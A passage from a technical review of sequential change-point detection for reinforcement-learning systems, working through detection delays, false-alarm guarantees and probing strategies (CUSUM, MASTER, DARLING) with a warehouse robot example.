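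Their own contribution is a way to size the bets. Before a change, every bet loses money on average because of the charge, and wealth lost over a long quiet period has to be regained later. Their method reserves some wealth for a new bettor at each possible starting time, so a bettor who begins just after the change has no earlier losses to regain. The method removes most of the settings that users previously had to tune, but it still assumes that, before the change, the scores are independent and come from one distribution. A raw sequence of states therefore remains unsuitable.

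### Requirements and costs side by side

In the table, A is a threshold, b is the same threshold on the logarithmic scale, and m is the buffer or block size.

| Test | What engineers need | False-alarm guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Both operators | ARL of at least e^b | Constant per transition |
| Bayesian posterior | Both operators and a prior for the time of change | Probability of an alarm before the change at most h | Constant per transition |
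| Generalised likelihood ratio | The old operator and a simple form for the new one | Requires calibration | Grows with the log, or with the window |
| Predictive likelihood ratio | The old operator | ARL of at least e^b | Constant per transition with one running estimate |
| Non-partitioned e-detector, two states | A range that contains both operators | ARL of at least A; a variant limits the probability of any false alarm to α | t terms per evaluation at time t, repeated during a search |
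| MMD test | Reference data from the old operator | ARL grows exponentially with the threshold, with constants that are hard to determine | About m² operations per transition, or m with separate blocks |
| Conditional-score CUSUM | Training data from both operators | As for the MMD test | Training two networks, then evaluating both and their derivatives at each transition |
| Conformal test with a fixed reference set | Independent scores from before the change | Probability of any false alarm at most α + (1 − α)δ | On the order of T² ln T for T observations in Liu and colleagues' version |

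## How long does detection take?

A threshold high enough to make false alarms rare also delays the alarm after a real change. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how much of this delay is unavoidable. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews his result and the work that followed from it.

Lorden's criterion is the expected delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable change time and the least favourable data before it. Let P be the old operator, Q the new one and γ the required ARL. Among all tests with an ARL of at least γ, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is about

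ln(γ) / D(Q ‖ P),

where D is the KL divergence. This is an asymptotic result: the ratio of the true minimum to the formula approaches one as γ grows.

### Why no test can do much better

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound in terms of accumulated evidence. An ARL of γ requires ln(γ) units of evidence before an alarm, and each observation after the change supplies D units on average. The paper is about detecting when a language model's output becomes unreliable. Its bound is between one and two tokens because each token supplies about 3.5 units, whereas a crossing of the worn junction supplies 0.0163.

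A test with a long ARL needs at least about ln(ARL)/D crossings to detect the worn floor reliably. Suppose a test detects it within m crossings at least half the time, whatever the earlier record. After m crossings, the likelihood ratio between the worn and sound floors is typically about e^(mD), so the records that trigger the alarm on the worn floor have a total probability of roughly ½e^(−mD) on the sound floor. Each stretch of m crossings without a change carries that chance of a false alarm, so the ARL cannot be much longer than 2m·e^(mD). Taking logarithms gives the bound on m, because the factor 2m has little effect when the ARL is long.

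A rigorous proof of the bound requires that the evidence rarely accumulate much faster than its average rate. The law of large numbers ensures this for independent observations. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a 1998 result by Tze Leung Lai that extends the bound to dependent data if the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant and a further technical condition holds.

CUSUM reaches the bound. In Lorden's proof, a new one-sided test starts at every observation, and each test has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM stops as soon as any of these tests stops, so it stops no later than the test that starts at the change point, which needs about ln(γ)/D observations on average.

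### The worn floor

When the slip probability at the warehouse junction rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the divergence is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.98) = 0.0163 per crossing.

For an ARL of 10,000 crossings, the formula gives a delay of 9.21/0.0163, or about 566 crossings. At five crossings per mission, that is 113 missions. During the delay, the robot slips about 28 times, 17 more than the old model predicts. If only one decision in twenty is a crossing, the delay is about 11,300 decisions.

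These figures apply to a test whose threshold comes from the guarantee, but they overstate the minimum delay. Starting from zero, CUSUM takes about 525 crossings on average with the guaranteed threshold of 9.21, but about 240 with a threshold of about 4.5, which is enough for an ARL of 10,000. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that a CUSUM test calibrated this way has the smallest worst-case delay at every ARL, not only at long ones. His proof applies to independent observations such as these crossings, so the minimum here is about 240.

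The gap arises because false alarms cluster. If the data since one starting time look like a worn floor by chance, so do the data since neighbouring starting times, which makes the ARL longer than the simple guarantee suggests. The formula more reliably predicts the effect of a stricter requirement. Each tenfold increase in the ARL adds about 141 crossings (ln(10)/0.0163) to the detection time.

Individual delays also vary widely. With the threshold at 9.21, their standard deviation is roughly 300 crossings, so a delay of 800 would not be unusual.

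Some engineers would rather limit the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period than its average frequency. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound for this case. Let T be the length of the period, δ_F the permitted probability of a false alarm and δ_D the permitted probability of missing the deadline for detection. The deadline must then be at least about

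[ln T + ln(1/δ_F) + ln(1 − δ_F − δ_D)] / K,

where K is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio after the change. K always exceeds the KL divergence, and at the junction it is 0.045. With T = 10,000, δ_F = 0.1 and δ_D = 0.05, the bound is about 250 crossings. This result too is asymptotic, in the length of the period.

### Average and worst-case delay

For CUSUM, the worst moment for a change is when the statistic is zero, because no earlier evidence counts towards the alarm. Moshe Pollak's milder criterion averages over the data before the change but still takes the worst change time. The leading term of the delay, ln(γ)/D, is the same under both criteria.

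The distinction matters little at the junction. The statistic stays close to zero while the floor is sound, so the average delay is only about 20 crossings shorter when the change comes at a typical moment.

In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) compare several tests in a simulation where the mean of normally distributed data rises by half a standard deviation. They calibrate every test to an ARL of 1,000, for which the formula gives a delay of 55 observations. All the tests are slowest when the change comes at the start. CUSUM has the smallest maximum delay, but the Shiryaev–Roberts and Bayesian tests detect later changes sooner. Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out that no test has the shortest expected delay for every change time. The worst case may therefore be the wrong basis for choosing a test for a system that is likely to run for months before anything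 changes.

The average also treats every observation of delay as equally harmful. If harm compounds, engineers can use an exponential penalty instead. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM that adds a constant to each score and is optimal for such a penalty.

### Operators with many states

In a larger MDP, each state-action pair has its own row of next-state probabilities, and the evidence comes only from the rows that the system uses. If the policy stays fixed, the divergence per decision is

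D = Σ w(s, a) × D(Q(· | s, a) ‖ P(· | s, a)),

where w(s, a) is the share of decisions, after the change, at which the system takes action a in state s. Saha and Ramdas derive this weighted average for a chain with two states. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, apply the same delay formula to an MDP whose transitions and rewards may both change.

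The weights refer to the period after the change because the evidence for the change comes from that period. Suppose the automatic door on the robot's route used to switch with probability 0.1 per minute in either state, and a fault now makes an open door close with probability 0.5, while a closed door still opens with probability 0.1. Only the row for the open door has changed, and its divergence is 0.51. Before the fault the door was open half the time, which would suggest a delay of about 36 minutes for an ARL of 10,000 minutes. After the fault it is open only one sixth of the time, so the weighted divergence is 0.085 per minute and the delay is about 108 minutes, three times as long.

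Rare visits slow detection in any system. If the robot crossed the junction once in 1,000 decisions instead of once in 20, 566 crossings would take 566,000 decisions, unless the system chose some actions to test its model.

### Small changes

For small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so halving the change about quadruples the delay. The table gives the delays from the formula for four new slip probabilities, with an ARL of 10,000 crossings and a test tuned to each value.

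| New slip probability | Divergence per crossing | Delay in crossings | Delay in missions | Extra slips before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0006 | 15,600 | 3,100 | 78 |
| 0.032 | 0.0031 | 2,960 | 590 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 0.0163 | 566 | 113 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 0.0843 | 109 | 22 | 9 |

Smaller increases in the slip rate cause more extra slips before the alarm, even though each crossing is safer, because the detection delay grows faster than the slip rate falls. A slip rate of 0.025 keeps the risk per mission within the warehouse's limit. Rates just above 0.032 are the difficult cases because they exceed that limit and take nearly 600 missions to detect.

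### Unknown operators

A test tuned to the wrong new operator takes longer to detect the change. If engineers tune CUSUM for a slip probability of 0.05 but the probability rises to 0.10, the delay is about 145 crossings instead of 109.

Estimating the new operator avoids this mismatch but has a cost of its own. For a broad class of distributions with K unknown parameters, Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound in which the required evidence rises from ln(γ) to

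ln(γ) + (K/2) ln ln(γ),

plus a constant. With one unknown slip probability and an ARL of 10,000, the extra term is 1.1, or 68 crossings. With nine unknown probabilities it is about 10, which already exceeds the original 9.21. A table with many unknown entries can therefore take far longer to monitor than the simple formula suggests, even if the overall divergence is the same.

Uncertainty about the old operator can matter even more. In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) consider tests that must keep their ARL for every member of a family of possible old distributions. The formula then uses the smallest divergence between the new distribution and any member of that family. If the guarantee has to cover every old slip probability compatible with the warehouse's log, the formula compares the new probability, 0.05, with the closest old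 one, 0.031. This lowers the divergence to 0.0051 and raises the delay from 566 to about 1,810 crossings. A longer log from before deployment would narrow the family and shorten the delay.

An ARL requirement can also be too weak for such families. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, constructs a case where every ARL lies between γ and γ + 2, yet the worst-case delay is at most two observations. This is possible because a few very long runs can keep the average high despite many early false alarms. Ramdas therefore also requires the probability of a false alarm within the first n observations to be at most n/γ, a limit that e-detectors satisfy.

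When neither operator is known, no test can detect a change at the very start, so the worst-case criterion cannot be used. Saha and Ramdas therefore assume a long record before the change. The delay of their two-state test is then at most about ln(γ)/D, the same as if both operators were known. Unlike the test's false-alarm guarantee, this bound is asymptotic.

Detection takes longer if the probability of ever raising a false alarm must be at most α. If the change comes after T observations, Saha and Ramdas's bound on the required evidence grows by about ln T + 2 ln ln(eT). For the original change at the door, from 0.1 to 0.5 in both states, with α = 1/10,000 and a change after 10,000 minutes, the bound on the delay rises from 18 to about 45 minutes, ignoring a constant.

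For tests that compare samples or learned scores, delays also grow in proportion to the logarithm of the ARL, but the available bounds have larger constants. Chen and colleagues bound the delay of their learned-score test by about (b + μ)/I, where b is the threshold, I is the average capped score after the change and μ is the constant from their false-alarm bound. The bound for Zhang and colleagues' block test is always more than twice the block length, so with blocks of 100 observations it cannot guarantee an average delay below 200 observations.

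### Many tests at once

Suppose a fleet of robots uses 1,000 such transitions, each as often as the original junction. If each had its own test with an ARL of 10,000 crossings, there would be about one false alarm for every ten crossings of each junction. To keep the overall rate at one per 10,000 crossings of each junction, each test needs an ARL of 10 million. This raises the threshold by ln(1,000) to about 16.1, and increases the delay by only 75 per cent, to about 990 crossings.

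The thresholds can differ. Halme and Koivunen describe a scheme in which each possible change gets a weight p, the weights add up to one, and the threshold for each change rises by ln(1/p). If the warehouse gives its most dangerous junction a weight of one tenth, the delay there is about 710 crossings, and the thresholds for the other junctions are slightly higher than before.

A single robot needs a smaller correction because it makes only one transition per decision. Each decision therefore adds only one coin to the betting game behind the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, however many tests are running. A threshold of ln(200,000), or 12.2, then guarantees an ARL of at least 200,000 decisions across all the tests, or 10,000 crossings if one decision in twenty is a crossing. The delay at the junction is about 750 crossings, whether the robot monitors 100 transitions or 10,000.

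When one cause affects many transitions, combining their evidence can shorten detection by more than multiple testing lengthens it. If ten known junctions wear equally, adding their scores gives ten times the divergence per round of crossings, and the delay falls to about 57 rounds. The best way to combine evidence depends on how many streams change. Halme and Koivunen simulate 100 streams, keeping the total divergence the same however many of them change. Methods designed for sparse changes are fastest when very few streams change, and a method that shrinks its estimates towards zero works better as more streams change.

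If each alarm leads to an inspection, engineers may care more about the proportion of alarms that are false. If they have a prior for the change times, they can control this proportion with a single threshold on the probability of change. Without a prior, existing methods that control it for every possible change time use thresholds that rise as monitoring continues. Halme and Koivunen point out that rising thresholds can make late changes slow to detect.

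### Gradual drift

Lorden's theorem assumes a sudden change, so it doesn't directly give a delay for gradual wear. The slow wear described earlier adds 0.00001 to the slip probability at each crossing, so the transition model becomes stale after about 1,200 crossings, when that probability passes 0.032. For a CUSUM test tuned to 0.05, the average score becomes positive at about crossing 1,280. The average scores from then on add up to the alarm threshold of 9.21 at about crossing 2,680, although chance runs of slips will usually trigger the alarm sooner.

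An alarm at crossing 2,680 would come 2,680 crossings after the wear began but only about 1,480 after the model became stale. The second figure is more useful for safety because the earlier drift was within the users' allowance.

A more serious problem arises when the reference data are updated as the drift continues. Suppose a test compares the latest 500 crossings with the 500 before them. At this rate of wear, their average slip probabilities differ by only 0.005, about half the standard error of the comparison. The difference stays the same as the slip probability climbs from 0.02 to 0.05, so the test may never detect the wear. If the test used the original log of 1,000 crossings as its reference, the difference would eventually approach 0.03, nearly three standard errors.

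Monitoring for slow wear needs a reference set that does not update automatically, even if the transition model does. Saha and Ramdas's requirement of a long record from before the change also suggests this, although their theory covers only sudden changes.

### Choosing a detection window

A test that uses only the last w crossings collects about 0.0163w units of evidence on the worn floor. To reach 9.21, the window must hold about 566 crossings, or about 3,000 for a rise to 0.032. At the extreme, the quality-control charts of the 1920s used a single observation, and a test like that can take very long to detect small changes.

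Some tests instead use a window to estimate the new operator from recent data, while adding up the evidence over a longer period. The window can then be much shorter than the delay. Halme and Koivunen, for example, run parallel versions with windows of 30 to 80 observations. Estimates from such short windows would be too erratic at the junction, where slips are rare.

Long windows cause errors when conditions switch back and forth. In *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes Under Stochastic Switching*, Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026) study a rule that averages the last m observations and picks the regime with the nearest mean. They prove that, with two regimes, a switch inside the window causes an error exactly half the time, averaged over the switch's possible positions and both directions.

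The proof pairs each window with its mirror image. Suppose the floor alternates between dry and wet. A window with 200 dry crossings followed by 550 wet ones has the same distribution of total slips as one with 550 wet crossings followed by 200 dry ones. The rule is therefore equally likely to return "wet" for both windows, but "wet" is correct only for the first, so the two error probabilities add up to one.

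This gives a bound on the probability of misjudging the current regime:

(error without a switch) + s(m − 1)/2,

where s is the probability of a switch at each observation. Let the slip probability be 0.02 on a dry floor and 0.05 on a wet one, with a switch every 10,000 crossings on average. The bound is about 13 per cent for a window of 200 crossings, 5 per cent for 750 and 15 per cent for 3,000. The best window is a compromise between noise and outdated data, and even with 750 crossings the average takes about 375 crossings after a switch to pass the midpoint between the regimes.

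Pambukyan and Nersisyan also compare the rule with the optimal rule, which uses the full probabilities of the observations and the switches. For normally distributed noise with equal variance and very rare switches, the best equal-weight window has twice the error of the optimal rule. Weights that decline exponentially with age reduce this factor to at most 1.39.

The window compares less well with the optimal rule when there are more than two regimes, because it has to be long enough to separate the closest pair. If the means are equally spaced, a switch to a regime two steps away causes twelve times as much error with the window as with the optimal rule. These results assume that engineers already know the mean of each regime, and they measure how often the rule misidentifies the current regime, not its delay at a given ARL. They apply better to recurring conditions, such as wet and dry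 floors, than to a previously unseen fault.

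## What if the change lies in actions the system rarely takes?

The delays calculated so far assume that the robot keeps crossing the junction. A system's policy determines which transitions appear in its log. If the policy avoids an action, no test on the log can detect a change in that action's outcomes, however large the change is.

Suppose the robot can also reach the far side of the warehouse by a ramp. In the original records it slipped on 5 per cent of ramp crossings, against 2 per cent at the junction. The ramp route takes six seconds longer without a slip, and each slip adds half an hour, so ramp trips average one minute longer and the planner never uses the ramp. Then the warehouse resurfaces the ramp, and its slip probability falls to 1 per cent. The ramp would now save an average of 12 seconds per trip. But the transition model still uses 5 per cent, so the planner keeps avoiding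 the ramp and the robot never makes the crossings that would correct the estimate.

Further learning does not solve this problem, because a good learning algorithm takes an action less often the worse that action looks. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues argue in *Learning Where to Look* (2026) that a policy learned in one stable period cannot be relied on to reveal the next change quickly, so detection needs forced exploration.

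A shield can permanently keep the system from detecting a change in an action it rarely takes. If the shield blocks every crossing whose estimated slip probability is above the tolerable 0.032, it blocks the ramp even when the planner selects it, so the system gets no new data to correct its estimate for the ramp.

The error only wastes time when a blocked action has improved, but it is more dangerous when an action has become worse. If the ramp is the fallback route and its slip probability has risen to 0.15, the log will contain no evidence of this until the junction closes and the robot has to use the ramp. Emergency manoeuvres have the same problem, since a well-run system seldom performs them.

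### Choosing actions for the evidence they give

In *controlled sensing*, the monitor chooses actions for what their outcomes will reveal and decides when to raise the alarm. If it were known which change had occurred, the monitor would always take the action whose outcomes had changed most, as measured by KL divergence. The shortest achievable delay would then be about ln(γ) divided by that action's divergence, where γ is again the required ARL.

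In practice, that action is not known in advance. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) starts with a list of candidate changes. With a small probability ε, the monitor takes a random action. Otherwise it takes the action that would be most informative if the best-fitting candidate were true. It selects that candidate using only data from the random actions. When false alarms are very rare, the expected detection delay is at most 8/(1 − ε) times that of an oracle given the change in advance, or about 8.9 times for ε = 0.1.

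Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, criticize this result for limiting false alarms only up to a fixed time m, since a detector could stop at time m + 1 and have no delay for any later change. They also calculate that the delay guaranteed for the rule is more than 160 times the proven lower bound, because the explicit lower bound contains a further factor of 1/20.

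Their own procedure uses the ARL and Lorden's worst-case delay. In each window of w observations, it takes q random actions. The rest of the time, it fits the candidates to the last w observations and takes the action with the largest divergence under the best fit. It then adds the outcome's log-likelihood ratio to a CUSUM statistic. Because the procedure fixes the candidate and the action before it sees the outcome, the usual threshold of ln(γ) still guarantees the ARL. The proof holds for any rule that chooses actions from past data, so engineers can revise a probing schedule without recalibrating the alarm.

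The monitor still needs some random actions because it can't distinguish between certain candidates from the results of other actions alone. If one of three ramps has changed, crossings of the first ramp look the same whether the change is on the second or the third. But the monitor needs only enough random actions to identify the right candidate, while the evidence needed for an alarm keeps growing as the ARL requirement becomes stricter. The share of random actions can therefore shrink towards zero, and the delay approaches the oracle's. Exploring at a fixed rate ε instead multiplies the delay by roughly 1/(1 − ε), an increase of 11 per cent for ε = 0.1.

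This result is less helpful for rare events. Veeravalli and colleagues bound the probability of picking the wrong candidate by (number of candidates − 1) × ρ^q, where ρ measures how similar the candidates look under random actions. If wear has raised the slip probability from 0.02 to 0.05 at one of two junctions, ρ is 0.9965, and reducing the bound to 10 per cent takes about 660 random crossings in each window. If the worn junction were known in advance, a test would need only about 566 crossings in total. The bound is not tight, but this case does not fit the theory's account of brief exploration followed by efficient detection.

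### Confidence bounds

Checking every action in turn wastes observations when only a few actions have changed. Huang and colleagues borrow a remedy from *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and sees only the outcome of the one it chose. Their procedure treats each log-likelihood ratio as a reward. It takes the action with the highest index,

(average log-likelihood ratio so far) + √(4v ln W / N),

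where N is the number of times it has taken that action, v is a bound on the variability of the ratios, and W is the length of an interval after which all averages and counts start again. The second term is large for actions that the procedure has rarely tried, so they get another chance.

The procedure needs restarts because, before a change, every average is negative and the one nearest zero belongs to the action that would reveal least. Without restarts, the procedure would settle on that action and be slow to leave it after the change. The procedure with restarts achieves the oracle's delay to leading order as the ARL grows, provided that W grows more slowly than ln(γ).

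The simulations use ten data streams, of which two change slightly and one changes a lot. Across several types of noise, the confidence-bound rule has the shortest delays for a given ARL, ahead of Veeravalli and colleagues' procedure, checking the streams in turn, and a greedy rule that can get stuck on a slightly changed stream. It also takes less computation than the windowed procedure, which has to compare every subset of streams that might have changed (1,023 subsets for ten streams). The theory assumes that each stream's old and new distributions are known. For unknown distributions, the paper gives a variant that uses a generalised likelihood ratio for each action, but tests it only in simulation.

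### Trading reward against detection

All these procedures choose actions purely for detection, but a deployed robot also has to make deliveries. Before an abrupt change, each probe of the ramp delays the robot by a minute with no benefit. After the change, each trip that still avoids the ramp wastes 0.2 minutes. The probing rate has to balance these two losses.

A CUSUM test tuned to the resurfaced ramp gains 0.0247 units of evidence per crossing, so it needs about 372 crossings to reach the threshold of 9.21. Let c be the cost of a probe, h the loss per trip after the change, n the number of probes needed and N the expected number of trips before the change. If the robot probes on a share ε of its trips, the total loss is about

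cεN + hn/ε,

which is smallest when ε = √(hn/(cN)). If the resurfacing comes after 100,000 trips, the best share is 0.027, or one trip in 37.

| Share of trips by the ramp | Trips from change to alarm | Minutes lost before the change | Minutes lost during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3,700 | 10,000 | 740 |
| 1 in 37 | 13,800 | 2,700 | 2,750 |
| 1 in 100 | 37,200 | 1,000 | 7,440 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 372,000 | 100 | 74,400 |

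A fixed schedule is inefficient because it doesn't probe more often as evidence of a change accumulates. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, limit the share of time a monitor may spend on each kind of observation before the change, and minimise the worst-case detection delay within those limits. Their example is a battery-powered security system with a low-power motion sensor and a video camera that is more informative but uses more power.

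For two sensors, the procedure starts with the better one and runs an ordinary CUSUM test. When the statistic falls below zero, it switches to the weaker sensor. It returns to the better one when the statistic climbs back to zero, or after a fixed maximum number of observations from the weaker one. Engineers can meet any limit on the use of the better sensor by tuning that maximum and how far the statistic may fall. The detection delay is longer than with the better sensor alone by only a constant, however large the ARL. Switching at random keeps using the weaker sensor after the change, so evidence of the change builds up more slowly.

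The theorem assumes that either sensor can detect the change and that the better one is known, but an ordinary trip across the junction gives no information about the ramp. The paper also covers monitors that sometimes make no observation, which is closer to the robot's situation.

The same principle shortens the delay at the ramp. The robot can use the ramp on consecutive trips until the CUSUM statistic drops below zero, then go back to the junction for 900 trips before it tries the ramp again. A safe ramp crossing adds 0.041 to the statistic and a slip subtracts 1.609, so most of these bursts of crossings on the old surface end at the first slip, after about 25 crossings on average. The ramp's share of trips before the change is still about one in 37. After the resurfacing, about 60 per cent of bursts continue until the alarm, and the average delay is roughly 1,400 trips instead of 13,800.

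### MASTER: detecting change through rewards

In a bandit problem every action is available at every step, but in an MDP the system must first reach a state where it can take the rarely used action, and it may not know how. Researchers usually judge algorithms for changing MDPs by *dynamic regret*, which is the reward the best policy for each period would have earned minus the reward the algorithm earned.

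*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) proposes MASTER, a wrapper that adds change detection to an existing learning algorithm. MASTER doesn't need to be told in advance how often or how much the environment changes. The underlying algorithm must supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, as many standard ones do.

MASTER divides time into blocks and runs several copies of the learning algorithm in each, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, up to the length of the block. It schedules the shorter copies at random. For example, a block of 1,024 rounds has 64 slots for copies that last 16 rounds, and if the algorithm's average regret falls as 1/√t, about eight of those slots receive a copy. When several copies are scheduled for the same round, the one with the shortest lifetime chooses the action and the others pause. Because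 each new copy starts with no data, it tries actions that the older copies have stopped taking. Short copies are used to detect large changes, and long copies to detect small ones.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, set out MASTER's two tests. Let ρ(t) be the average regret per round that the learning algorithm guarantees over t rounds, T the total number of rounds, and δ the permitted probability of error. Both thresholds use the inflated value

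ρ̂(t) = 6 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) ρ(t).

- Test 1 runs when a copy finishes. It raises an alarm if the copy's average reward exceeds the lowest optimistic estimate in the block by at least 9ρ̂, taken at the length of the copy's life.
- Test 2 runs after every round. It raises an alarm if the rewards since the start of the block fall short of the optimistic estimates by at least 3ρ̂ on average, taken at the time since the block began.

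Test 1 would respond to the resurfaced ramp, since a fresh copy could earn more there than the older copies predicted was possible. Test 2 would respond to the worn junction. An alarm from either test restarts the procedure. Because both tests monitor rewards, a new penalty for late delivery can also trigger them, and an alarm does not show which transition has changed.

The thresholds turn out to be far too high. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test statistic can exceed 1. The theory also requires ρ(t) to be at least 1/√t, which makes the threshold of Test 1 at least

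54 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √T.

For a million rounds this is more than 15. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that it stays above 1 until T reaches 1.24 billion, even under the most favourable assumptions. Test 2's threshold is one third as high, so by the same calculation it could respond from about 80 million rounds. Realistic settings require many more rounds. With the regret function Wei and Luo propose for bandits, the minimum for a choice between just two actions is 143 billion.

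Without working tests, MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret guarantee is also uninformative at these horizons. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that for any horizon T up to 4 × 10¹⁴, the bound on regret is larger than T, the most any algorithm could lose.

In a later paper, *DARLING*, the same three researchers (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) also report an error in the proof of MASTER's guarantee, which they believe nobody can repair. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probability of scheduling a copy, but it still uses the original probability. The researchers are proposing a competing method, and the guarantee may hold even if this proof is invalid. The problem with the thresholds does not depend on this dispute, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

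### Restarted Bayesian detection

Another approach, *Bayesian online change-point detection*, monitors the transitions themselves. It assigns a probability to each possible time of the last change. After each observation, it raises the probabilities of the times for which the data collected since then predicted that observation well. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) extends a restarting version of this method from yes-or-no outcomes to any finite number of next states.

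They combine the detector with UCRL2, a learning algorithm that plans as if the true operator were the most favourable one compatible with its data. Their bound on the combined algorithm's regret has two parts:

D·O·√(A·T·K ln(T/δ)) + K ln(K/δ) / (smallest KL divergence between successive operators).

Here D is the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are farthest apart, O and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of steps, and K is the number of changes. The first part is the loss from relearning after each change. The second is the loss from late detection, which grows without limit as the changes become fainter.

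The method assumes that the system can reach every state from every other and that the changes do not depend on what the system does. A floor that wears faster the more the robot uses it violates the second condition. The bound also does not solve the problem of detecting changes in actions the system avoids. UCRL2's optimism makes it try an action that might still be best given the data, but this effect weakens as evidence against the action accumulates. Alami and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier algorithms on synthetic problems.

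### DARLING: scheduled probing

DARLING, short for Detection Augmented Reinforcement Learning, deals with avoided actions directly. Like MASTER, it is a wrapper around an existing learning algorithm. It works in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps, and keeps learning and detection separate:

1. In ordinary episodes, the learning algorithm acts and learns as usual.
2. At a set frequency, DARLING inserts a probing episode in which it picks every action uniformly at random. The learning algorithm never sees these data.
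3. For each combination of state, action and step, a detector watches the probed rewards. For each possible next state, another detector watches a stream of ones and zeros that records whether the transition led there.
4. If any detector raises an alarm, DARLING resets the learning algorithm and all detection histories at the end of the episode.

The number of streams grows quickly. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 800 reward streams and 8,000 transition streams. The detectors can be generalised likelihood ratio tests or any other tests whose detection delay grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

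Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING's dynamic regret grows as √(S·A·H³·N·T), apart from logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. A fourfold increase in the number of changes therefore doubles the regret. The probing frequency that achieves the rate is

√(k·S·A·H) / (2√T (ln T)²),

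where k increases by one at each restart. Apart from the logarithms, it rises with the square root of the rate of change, as the best share of ramp trips did.

The proof needs two assumptions. Random actions must reach every state at every step with at least some probability p, and successive changes must be far enough apart for the detectors to collect their samples. Collecting n samples of each combination takes on the order of A·n/(p × probing frequency) episodes, where A is the number of actions. With four actions, p = 0.05, 100 samples and one probing episode in 100, that is 800,000 episodes. The probability p can also be much smaller. If the robot reaches a loading dock only after ten correct left-or-right choices, random actions get there about once in 1,024 episodes.

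DARLING earned more total reward than its competitors on ten benchmark problems, five with tables of states and five with a linear structure. The runs with abrupt changes lasted 50,000 episodes and had between about 9 and 659 changes on average. Other runs used gradual drift. Most of the runs violated the assumptions behind the proof, so the results suggest that the method is robust.

These experiments are weaker evidence that the detectors work, because they measure total reward rather than detection delays or false alarms. For a 50,000-episode run on an MDP with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the formula above gives one probing episode in about 1,850 at the start. Without restarts, the whole run would have 27 probing episodes, which average less than one observation per combination of state, action and step. The paper's threshold requires at least 14 observations before an alarm, even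 when a transition goes from impossible to certain. Some of DARLING's advantage in runs of this length may therefore come from the learning algorithms inside it. The comparison with MASTER has a similar limitation, because 50,000 episodes is far too short for MASTER's tests to respond.

### When probing is unsafe

Regret measures total lost reward, so it can be low even when a few probes are disastrous. A probing episode that picks actions uniformly at random would include every action that a shield is meant to block. Even if the robot can choose only between the junction and the old ramp, a mission of five random crossings has a slip risk of 0.163, above the warehouse's limit of 0.15. Over 100,000 trips, probing the old ramp once in 37 trips would cause about 81 more slips than always using the junction.

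One solution is to use part of the safety margin to probe rarely taken actions. Four junction crossings and one ramp crossing give a predicted risk of 0.124 per mission, which is within the limit but cuts the margin from 0.054 to 0.026. However, this prediction relies on the estimate that the probe is meant to check. If the ramp's slip probability has risen to 0.10 since the last crossing, the true risk of the mission is 0.170, which exceeds the limit. A probe is safest when the estimate is still right, but there is less reason to assume it is right the longer the action has gone untried.

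Practising inside the transition model does not help, because the model reproduces the old operator. A measurement from outside the model can help. For example, a technician with a friction meter could test the ramp without sending a loaded robot over it. Lubenia and Banerjee's method would then apply, with the inspection as the costly observation.

A system can also probe safer actions instead of a dangerous one if their outcomes are linked. In the version of DARLING for *linear MDPs*, a known list of d features describes each state-action pair, and the transition probabilities and average rewards are linear in those features. Any change in the operator must then appear in every set of pairs whose features span all d dimensions, so DARLING probes only one such set at each step. If slip probability depended linearly on slope and surface wear, crossing several gentle slopes could reveal a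 change that also affects the steep ramp. This inference depends on the accuracy of the linear model, and it fails for a fault that affects only the ramp, such as a patch of oil.

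## How well is drift detected when the transition model is a neural network?

Most robots have too many possible states to list in a table, and few have a known set of features that explains every transition, so their transition model is usually a neural network. When drift makes the network stale, its prediction error grows, and most detectors look for that increase.

### Measuring the error

Suppose the warehouse robot's network predicts that the robot will roll 1.00 metre in the next second, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, but it rolls only 0.90 metres. The simplest score is the squared error, 0.01. A likelihood score also accounts for the predicted spread. Under a normal distribution, falling two standard deviations short adds ½ × 2² = 2 to the negative log-likelihood, compared with an exact prediction. On a rough stretch of floor, where the network predicts a standard deviation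 of 0.10 metres, the same miss adds only 0.5. A detector that uses squared error tends to give higher scores on rough floor even when nothing has changed.

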